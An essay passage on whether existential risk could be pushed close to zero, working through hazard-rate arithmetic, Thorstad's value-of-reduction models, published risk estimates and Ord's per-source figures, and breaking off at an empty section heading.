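# Whether existential risk can be reduced to near zero, and how capable an AI that would take

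## What existential risk is, and the claim that it could fall close to zero

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Philosophers and forecasters have argued for more than two decades about how large that probability is. A narrower debate is about how small it could become. Some writers on the long-term future argue that humanity could reduce the risk to almost zero and keep it there, and some of them think only very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do this.

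### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its first careful definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved "existential" for those that are both global and terminal, whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition depends more on whether humanity can recover than on how many people die. A world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would both be global and horrible, but Bostrom classes them as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover.

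In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom wrote of "premature" extinction. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and nobody should count that as a catastrophe to plan against. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

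Extinction is the simplest case. An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across, like the one that struck Yucatán 65 million years ago, might kill everybody.

In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation does not come back. A nuclear war and the famine after it might leave scattered groups living in stone-age conditions. The war would be an existential catastrophe if their descendants never rebuilt civilisation, but not if they eventually did, even after a thousand years.

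In a permanent dystopia, civilisation may keep all its technology. One example is a world government that crushes all dissent and has the means to stay in power forever. It differs from Bostrom's ten-year empire only in that it never ends. The possibility of dystopia complicates plans to abolish existential risk, because a global police state might protect people from asteroids, plagues and bombs and still be an existential catastrophe itself.

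Bostrom's own four classes are slightly different. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and in "crunches" human life goes on but never develops much further. In the other two classes an advanced civilisation does arise, but in "shrieks" it realises only a very narrow part of what would be desirable, and in "whimpers" it slowly loses the things people value.

The probability in these definitions depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not yet rule ignition out. Existential risk can therefore fall either because people make the world safer or because they learn that a danger was never there.

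### Hazard rates, state risks and transition risks

A hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in one period, given survival until then. If a house on a flood plain has a 1 in 100 chance of being washed away each year, its hazard rate is 1% a year. Cumulative risk is the sum of the hazard rates over the time considered, so the house's cumulative risk over thirty years is 30%. The actual chance of losing the house in that time is 26%, which is lower because the house can be lost only once. The difference is small when the cumulative risk is low, but it grows as the risk adds up. Over a hundred years the cumulative risk is 100%, yet the house has a 37% chance of surviving.

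A homeowner on a flood plain faces a state risk, which accrues for as long as a condition lasts. If the owner can move to a hill across the river by floating the house over on a barge, with a 5% chance that it sinks, the crossing is a transition risk, which is run once in moving from one condition to another. An owner who plans to stay thirty years should probably cross, but one who is selling next spring should not. For humanity, the usual example of a state risk is nuclear arsenals, and that of a transition risk is building superintelligence for the first time, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Waiting adds to a state risk but doesn't by itself change a transition risk, although people can use the time to make the transition safer.

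A risk can be partially reduced or nearly eliminated. If the owner puts the house on stilts and halves the hazard rate, to 0.5% a year, the reduction is partial, because the rate is still of the same order of magnitude. Near-elimination means lowering the rate by several orders of magnitude and keeping it there, as moving to the hill might do if it cut the rate from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in a million. Most work on existential risk aims at partial reduction and would be well worth doing for that alone. The claim that risk could fall close to zero is about near-elimination, and evidence for one kind of reduction is not evidence for the other.

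### Existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *Existential security*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes it as the first stage of Ord's grand strategy for humanity. The next stages are a long period of reflection about what to do with the future, and then doing it. To reach existential security, humanity has to survive the pressing risks of the present, which Ord calls preserving its potential, and then virtually eliminate later risks, which he calls protecting its potential.

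The wiki entry describes the second part as making eventual failure impossible, which is stronger than what Ord argues for. Ord thinks that zero risk is an impossible target and that attempts to hit it might do harm. What he wants is a small total over the whole future, and he illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose humanity gets existential risk down to 1% per century and holds it there. That would be a large achievement, but humanity would then last only another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already existed. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

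(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%,

however many centuries pass. A constant rate would also serve, provided it were tiny. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, a trillion years carry a total risk of about 1%.

Ord doubts that keeping the rate of risk falling forever would necessarily take ever greater effort, because some work, such as research into the risks or building institutions to manage them, reduces risk in many centuries at once. He also thinks that the stock of dangerous new technologies may be limited, so a civilisation that reached the ceiling of technology would stop adding hazards. Both points are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements, and the second depends on a ceiling that nobody has observed.

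### The time of perils

If existential risk is high now and could later be very low, the present is a dangerous period between two safer ones. This period is usually called the time of perils. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* credits the idea to thinkers such as the astronomer Carl Sagan, and dates the danger from when humans began to pose risks to themselves. Sagan used the phrase in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he imagined civilisations across the galaxy acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do and survive, while others perish.

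The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He wrote that people now live at the hinge of history, and that if they act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. He expected humanity to escape the danger partly by spreading beyond Earth. Ord calls the same period the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945. According to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord thinks humanity cannot keep taking such risks and will destroy itself unless it soon becomes much safer.

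This claim combines two others, that existential risk rose in the twentieth century and that it will fall again. The first is fairly easy to believe, and only it has much historical support. Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of that century, apart from the very rare comet or asteroid. The second is a prediction. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* states the hypothesis only as the claim that people now live in a period of unusually high risk, which one could accept while expecting the period never to end.

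### How high people think the risk is now

Existential risk has no track record from which to measure it, so the available figures are judgements. The best known is Ord's. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an older one from a conference in Oxford. The revised text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the March 2026 value of a running estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The newest expert figures come from a survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions. These figures are answers to different questions, though they often appear side by side as if the question were the same.

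| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Any existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | 1 in 6 |
| Conference participants, in Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction | 2008 to 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Metaculus users, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction or near-extinction | 2026 to 2100 | 5% (mean) |
| AI experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die within five years, from any cause, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 to 2100 | 15% (median) |
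| The same experts | The same death toll, from AI, if progress is rapid | 2026 to 2100 | 10% (median) |
| The same experts | The same death toll, from AI, if progress is slow | 2026 to 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2026 to 2050 | 70% (median) |

Only Ord's figure here covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and it is one person's considered judgement. It is easy to misreport. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Ord for a one in six probability of human extinction by 2100, which gets both the event and the date wrong.

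The 19% figure warrants more caution. Sandberg and Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire among people who had chosen to spend four days discussing global catastrophe, and they advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They also excluded blank answers, which would push the median up if some of those blanks meant zero. The survey is also dated. Its participants put 5% on extinction by weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, the same as on extinction by superintelligent AI.

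The 2026 survey concerns a much milder event. If a tenth of humanity died within five years, the survey's threshold, about 800 million people would die and more than seven billion would remain. The experts' 15% should therefore be well above their probability of sudden extinction. Their probability of existential catastrophe as a whole could still be higher than 15%, because a permanent dystopia need not kill anyone. The 15% is also conditional on rapid progress, described in the survey as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The superforecasters' 70% is even less informative about existential risk, because it concerns an event with fifty deaths, which is on the scale of a bad accident.

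Spread evenly over the years, Ord's figure comes to about 0.18% a year, the 2008 median to 0.23% and the Metaculus mean to 0.07%. These are fairly close, given how differently people arrived at them. But the risk varies from year to year if much of it lies in a single transition. Individual estimates also differ widely. For AI alone, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses at the probability of doom ranging from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky).

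Forecasting accuracy has not so far shown whose estimates of existential risk to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which, as Hadshar explains in a write-up with the institute, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions had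 almost no correlation with what people believed about risk by 2100. The figures in the table are good evidence of what informed people think, but weak evidence of how large the risk is.

### The dispute, and how to judge a claim

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on long-run risks, thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries", provided that civilisation survives that long, according to a 2022 remark reported on the EA Forum. Others, including the philosopher David Thorstad, see no good reason to expect such a fall. Both sides can accept a one in six risk for this century, even if one expects one in a million for the century after next and the other expects the risk to stay at one in six, which would give humanity about six more centuries on average. They disagree about whether the technology that made the risk high will also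 make it very low, and whether anyone could then keep it there.

Suppose someone claims that an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably pursues what its developers or users intend) would make existential risk negligible. Judging this claim takes several steps, roughly in this order.

1. Fix the target. "Negligible" might mean 1 in 1,000 per century or 1 in a billion, and the second is a million times smaller. The claim should also cover collapse and dystopia, or admit that it concerns extinction only.
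2. Split the present risk by source. Asteroids, arsenals, engineered diseases and AI call for different remedies, and some of the remedies need no AI at all.
3. Find out how far ordinary prevention goes and where it stops working. Growing wealth belongs here too, since richer societies may buy more safety.
4. Write down what the AI would have to do about whatever is left, and only then ask how capable it must be. Something well short of superintelligence may be enough.
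5. Weigh the transition risk of building that AI against the state risk of going without it for longer.
6. Check whether the low rate would last through changes of government, new rivals and new technology, for a thousand years as well as for fifty.
7. Ask what evidence could show that the rate really is so low. A century without catastrophe proves little, because at a rate of 1 in 100 per century people would see exactly that 99 times out of 100.

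## Setting the target: how low the risk must go, and what the last part is worth

How low existential risk has to go depends on how long humanity should last. A rate of risk that makes the next century fairly safe can still make extinction almost certain within a million years, so some targets that sound strict are too weak.

### How survival depends on the hazard rate

Let r₁ be the hazard rate in the first century from now, r₂ the rate in the second, and so on. Humanity gets through T centuries only by getting through each of them, so its chance of doing so is

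S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T).

Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if this product stays above some positive number no matter how many centuries are included. That happens exactly when the rates add up to a finite number and no century's rate is 1. Each factor 1 − r is at most e^(−r), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the rates, and it falls toward zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the rates must eventually stay below one half. From then on, 1 − r is at least e^(−2r), so the product levels off above zero.

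If risk is continuous rather than counted century by century, the rule simplifies to S = e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk. For the house on the flood plain, X is 0.3 over thirty years, so S is 74%.

The table applies the product to five paths that the hazard rate might follow.

| Hazard rate per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, constant | 1 in 5 billion | practically 0 | 0 |
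| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 20% at first, halving every century | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% at first, halving until it reaches 0.01%, then constant | 64% | 24% | 0 |
| 20% at first, falling as 1/t (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%, …) | 34% | 14% | 0 |

A constant existential risk of 0.1% per century would be about 170 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in six, but it would still give humanity only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years. A risk that starts at 20% and halves every century would give far better odds, because the risks for all centuries add up to only 40%.

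On the 1/t path, the risk per century keeps falling and is down to 0.002% after a million years, yet humanity still dies out eventually with probability 1, because the rates fall too slowly for their sum to stay finite. If they fell as 1/t² instead, they would add up to 33%, and humanity would have a 70% chance of lasting forever. Establishing existential security therefore requires showing that risk will fall fast enough, not only that it will keep falling.

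### Three different targets

People who say existential risk should be negligible may want a safe century, a safe million years, or a real chance of lasting as long as physics allows.

A 99% chance of surviving one century requires an existential risk of 1% for that century, a seventeenfold reduction from one in six. A 99% chance of surviving a million years at a constant rate requires a risk of about 1 in a million per century, which is ten thousand times stricter. Even odds of surviving a million years require about 1 in 14,000 per century.

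Humanity has no real chance of lasting indefinitely if the risk per century stays constant at any level above zero. The chance of survival is e^(−R), where R is the cumulative risk over the whole future, so even odds require R to be at most 0.69. A century at one in six adds 0.18 to R, and a century at 20% adds 0.22. Three centuries at 20% leave a 51% chance of survival, and after a fourth no later improvement can restore even odds. Someone with this target should therefore care about when the risk falls as much as about how low it gets.

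### What a reduction is worth

David Thorstad has worked out how much different reductions would be worth. He wanted to test the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes, such as fighting poverty. In Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing more of value happens. The expected value of the future is then

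V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risk unchanged. The cut raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century, because at the higher risk the cut removes more risk but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

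Comparing halvings may be unfair, since removing one percentage point might take similar effort at any level of risk. But comparing percentage points is even less favorable to anyone who thinks risk is high, because going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

Either way, saving one century's worth of risk can't be worth more than v/r, and cutting it by a fraction can't be worth more than v. To get more out of the model, the cut has to last. If it applies in every century, from now on and forever, it is worth

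(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

The fraction f/(1 − f) grows without limit as f approaches 1. The table shows the value of cutting a starting risk of 20% by different amounts and for different lengths of time. The columns for one century and every century come from Thorstad's formulas, and the column for ten centuries follows from the same model.

| Size of the cut | Rate left | Lasts one century | Lasts ten centuries | Applies in every century |
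|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 5/9 v |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5v | 3.3v | 5v |
| 90% | 2% | 0.9v | 8.2v | 45v |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.99v | 9.8v | 495v |
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.999v | 10v | 4,995v |

If the cut in risk is permanent, most of the value comes from removing the last part. Removing the first 90% of the risk is worth 45v, and removing the next 9% is worth another 450v. This is the best argument for aiming at near-elimination rather than partial reduction, but it depends entirely on permanence. If the cut lasts only ten centuries, going from 90% to 99% adds 1.6v instead of 450v. Even zero risk for a thousand years would be worth just 10v, because humanity would then return to a 20% risk and the same short future as before. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to effects that last for varying lengths of time. That seems to be the right thing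 to measure, because an institution that abolishes risk but collapses after a few centuries has done a lot of good without securing a long future.

At f = 1, the formula gives infinity. Thorstad accepts this in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, the version of the argument he published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, but adds that he knows of no proposed intervention that could eliminate all future risk.

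Nearly eliminating one source of risk is worth astronomical amounts only if all the others are eliminated too. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of the value of reducing one risk often ignore this background risk. Suppose engineered diseases carry a 3% risk per century. If they were the only danger, removing 99% of that risk in every century would be worth 3,300v. If other dangers add 17%, the same reduction is worth less than 0.9v, because the other dangers would soon end humanity anyway.

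### If later centuries are worth more

The constant v is plainly unrealistic, since future centuries may hold many more people living longer and better lives. Thorstad also tries models in which value grows. If a century's value rises in proportion to its number, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. If value rises with the square of the number, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth makes the cut worth more in every case, but most where risk is already low, since a civilisation that expects to last only a few centuries won't see much of that growth.

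An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might happen if people settled space in all directions at a fixed speed. The 10% cut is then worth 60.5v even at a risk of 20%. Thorstad rejects unlimited exponential growth as implausible. If today's average income of about $12,000 grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries.

These models leave out a more modest possibility, that value jumps soon and then levels off. Suppose every century after this one is worth a thousand times as much as this one. Then the same 10% cut at 20% risk is worth 80v, even if later risk doesn't fall. So Thorstad's cap on the value of reducing this century's risk is measured in units of typical future centuries, which might be large. A value of 80v is far more than 0.1v, but it may not count as astronomical, since it is far below the numbers that usually appear in arguments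 about the far future.

### When high risk is only temporary

In the models so far, risk stays high forever unless somebody lowers it. The time of perils hypothesis changes that. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then drop to a much lower rate q. The value of the future is now

V = v(1 − r) + … + v(1 − r)^N + (1 − r)^N × V_safe, where V_safe = v(1 − q)/q.

V_safe is what the future would be worth to people who had already come through the dangerous period. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

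fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The term before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The rest of the value comes from the term after it. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut when the risk is 20% as follows.

| Later risk per century (q) | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
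| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

This table is correct, but the paper's text around it gives the value as 160 centuries when the dangerous period lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.1%. At 0.1%, the formula gives 16v. Getting 160v requires a later risk of 0.01%, ten times lower than the text implies. The accepted manuscript of *High risk, low reward* has the same error.

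So cutting risk now is worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Each tenfold fall in q multiplies the value by about ten, and at 1 in a million per century a 10% cut now would be worth 16,000v if N = 2. Lengthening the dangerous period reduces the value just as quickly. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death per day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should work hard to raise it, while the second has less than 1 chance in 10^35 and would do better to enjoy the time left.

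In this model, pessimism about present risk can make reducing it more valuable, which is an exception to Thorstad's general conclusion that pessimism makes it less valuable. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest at r = 1/N, so if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, a proportional cut becomes more valuable as present risk rises, up to 50%. If the period is longer, the maximum comes at a lower risk, and pessimism beyond that level weakens the case for prevention.

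Shulman forecasts that the danger will be brief, with risk falling within a few centuries, which would put humanity towards the left of the table. According to the EA Forum, he bases this forecast on the joint effect of several technologies. Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting such a fall (growing wisdom, economic growth and the settlement of space) and finds none of them good enough.

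His argument about wisdom shows why halfway measures that would be very welcome in ordinary politics are too small to nearly eliminate the risk. If humanity became more united, governments might care about everybody's survival and not just their own citizens'. But India and China each already hold more than 15% of the world's population, so their governments would care about less than seven times as many people as they do now. For a country with 5%, the factor would be twenty. Even if risk fell twentyfold, which is generous, a 20% risk would only fall to 1%, the row of the table with almost no value in it.

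Thorstad called the hypothesis probably false in the 2022 version of his paper, but in the 2023 version, *High risk, low reward*, he calls it a questionable assumption. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since showing that three arguments are inconclusive doesn't show that their conclusion is false. Both versions leave aside, in a footnote, the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad says this question is too large for one paper, which is reasonable, so his papers are no evidence against the claim that very advanced AI could bring risk close to zero. If anything, they make that claim more important, because they weaken the alternatives.

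### What follows from not knowing the later risk

The formulas treat later risk as known, but nobody knows it, and a small credence in a very safe future can account for most of the expected value. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that risk per century will stay at 20% forever, and gives a 1% chance to it falling to 1 in a million after two centuries. A 10% cut now is worth 0.1v in the likely case and 16,000v in the unlikely one. The expected value is about 160v, the same as for a person who is certain that later risk will be 0.01%. On this view, defenders of existential risk reduction only need to show that a safe future isn't absurd, even if it is unlikely.

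A constant rate is also a poor summary of what people believe when they are uncertain about the risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% per century forever or 0.1% per century forever, the average for the first century is about 10%. If humanity survives ten centuries, it is probably in the safer world, and the average for the next century is about 2%. The average falls because survival makes the higher rate less likely, even though the underlying risk hasn't changed. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates the average over long periods.

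The value of cutting existential risk should be calculated separately for each possible world, then averaged. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity is already safe, with a risk of 1 in a million per century, and an even chance that it faces a 20% risk every century forever. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1v in both worlds, because the safe world has hardly any risk to remove and the dangerous world has a short expected future. Averaging the risk and the value of survival before multiplying them gives the wrong answer. The average risk this century is about 10%, so the cut lowers it by one percentage point, and the average value of surviving the century is about 500,000v, which gives 5,000v. That figure combines the dangerous world's risk with the safe world's long future. For the cut to have astronomical value, we need some credence that the *same* world is dangerous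 now and very safe later.

Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, even a one in a million chance that a strong time of perils hypothesis is true can give astronomical values, but he has several replies to the argument.

Risk must stay low once it falls. It might drop by several orders of magnitude and stay there for a while, but still flare up now and then. At a steady 0.01% per century, the future is worth about 10,000v, but if risk returns to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the future is worth only about 480v. The probability we assign to low risk later therefore adds much less to the expected value of the future than it seems to, unless it is the probability of low risk without relapses.

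He also thinks the credence should start out very low. Few quantities in nature rise, fall to almost nothing and then stay there forever, so without a positive argument he would give the hypothesis less than one in a million. At one in a million, the 16,000v case adds just 0.016v to the average. It stops dominating the average at a credence of around 1 in 160,000. Whether the argument from uncertainty works therefore depends on where between 1% and one in a million a reasonable credence lies, and on how low the later risk might be.

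One in a million seems too low a probability for the hypothesis. Humanity has lived with low existential risk for most of its history, so part of the hypothesis is that risk will return to something like its old level, which isn't a bizarre trajectory. According to *High risk, low reward*, Ord puts all natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the lowest rate in Thorstad's table. But the technologies that raised the risk won't disappear, so it won't fall automatically. And a rate of 1 in 10,000 per century gives humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so a better chance would require risk to fall lower than it has ever been.

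Thorstad's remaining answer is that doubts add up. Suppose the case for reducing existential risk starts out 10^15 times stronger than the case for the best ordinary charity. A credence of 1 in 100,000 in the time of perils reduces that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory behind the calculation, and about whether the future will be good, may each reduce it by a few more orders of magnitude. The case might survive all this, but its advantage would no longer be so large that the details can't matter. Another worry applies to any argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous gain outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many of them see it as a sign that the underlying decision theory is wrong. This worry has little force when the credence is 10%, but becomes serious when it is one in a million.

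### Risk that comes from transitions

Another objection is that a century is the wrong unit, because much of the present risk may come from a transition that happens only once. Suppose humanity will build superintelligence once, at a 20% risk, and is equally likely to do so in any of the next five centuries, with no other dangers. Seen from today, the risk in each of those centuries is 4%. Someone who treated that as a permanent rate would give humanity a 1.7% chance of lasting 10,000 years, when the actual chance is 80%.

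If the risk comes from a transition, it can fall suddenly afterwards because the dangerous thing has been done and nobody has to do it again. A fall of many orders of magnitude would then not be surprising. Cutting the transition risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth about 200v if the later rate were 0.01%.

But getting through a transition doesn't necessarily end the risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and it left behind a state risk that has lasted ever since. Superintelligence might do the same if people could go on misusing it or building dangerous new versions. There may also be many more transitions to come. If dangerous inventions keep arriving at a steady pace and each carries a similar risk, the sum of the risks grows without limit and humanity again faces a constant hazard rate. The rule about sums applies to transitions as much as to centuries, so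 anyone who expects to be safe after one transition has to explain why no more will follow, or why each will be much less risky than the last.

### Why partial reduction still matters

All the values so far count future generations fully. For people alive now, partial reduction looks much better.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what people alive today should be willing to pay for their own safety, placing no value on future generations. He uses the value of about $10 million per life that United States agencies apply to safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is twenty years away, people could pay 5% to 6% of GDP every year to remove it entirely and break even. Jones notes that Americans gave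 up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

Whether such spending is wise also depends on how much risk it removes, which Jones has to guess. In his main example, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of them.

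These spending figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or some $134,000 per person. It removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years are counted, the best level of spending is zero at a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk. The simulations appear to have the same problem.

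That doesn't undermine the basic calculation, because a cut from 1% to 0.67% is still worth $33,000 to every American, or about 40% of a year's GDP, and anything that achieved it for less would be worth doing. A 10% risk isn't an outlandish assumption either. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Thorstad agrees that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for people alive today, and says that his arguments do little to challenge that view.

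In Thorstad's simple model, by contrast, removing a third of this century's risk is worth only a third of a century. Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. A large part of the benefit to present people comes from the first, crude reductions. Cutting a one-off risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth $90,000 to each of them at Jones's value of life. Cutting it further to 0.01% is worth another $9,000, and then to 0.001% just $900. If these percentages are instead permanent risks per century, and we count the whole future, the same three steps add 900, 9,000 and 90,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has strong reasons to pay for partial reduction, but very little reason to pay much, or to run a new risk, for the last part. The case for near-elimination depends almost entirely on the value of future generations,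 and on the safety lasting long enough to benefit them.

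## Splitting the total by source, and finding what known means can nearly remove

Ord's estimate of one in six is the total of separate guesses about eleven sources of risk. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists them all.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the 100 years from 2020 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
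| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |

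According to the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the category "other human-made risks" covers permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

The eleven figures add up to 19.0%. If the sources are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is slightly lower:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × …) ≈ 17.8%.

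The same product gives the risk that would be left if somebody removed some of the sources altogether.

| Sources removed altogether | Risk left over 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| All natural risks, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage | 17.6% |
| Engineered pandemics | 15.0% |
| Unaligned AI | 8.7% |
| Unaligned AI and engineered pandemics | 5.6% |
| Unaligned AI, engineered pandemics, and the "unforeseen" and "other" groups | 0.3% |

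The total risk depends mostly on the largest remaining source. Eliminating engineered pandemics would lower the total by less than three percentage points, and eliminating nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard together would lower it by about a quarter of a point. Even the risk in the last row is far above 1 in a million per century, the total required for a safe million years. Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes alone is a hundred times that limit, and his estimate for asteroids is equal to it.

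These results depend on guesses, and Ord warns that each one could easily be three times too high or too low. The figure for AI could then be anywhere from 3.3% to 30%, which by itself would move the total between 12% and 36%. Michael Aird, who wrote the essay on Ord's estimates, thinks even this range may be too narrow, and that it may be appropriate to be uncertain about the order of magnitude.

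A database compiled by Aird (2020) includes much lower figures from James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*. He put existential risk from AI at 0.05% over a century and extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, though he asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. If we put both into Ord's table, the total is still 5.6%, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" groups. In any such list, the item with the highest guess is also the most likely to be an overestimate, just as the winner of an auction has often paid too much.

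Ord's estimates also assume that humanity will recognise the danger and act on it. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if it didn't. Subtracting the full benefit of prevention from the figures in the table would therefore count some of it twice.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. In a later interview with The Generalist, he still put the total at roughly one in six.

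The fall in climate risk was partial and had two causes. Emissions are now heading for the lower half of the range that scientists once considered, partly because governments and companies acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. Ord points out that only the first change made the world safer. The panel also now expects several kinds of harm at lower temperatures than before, which offsets part of the gain.

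### Three layers of defence

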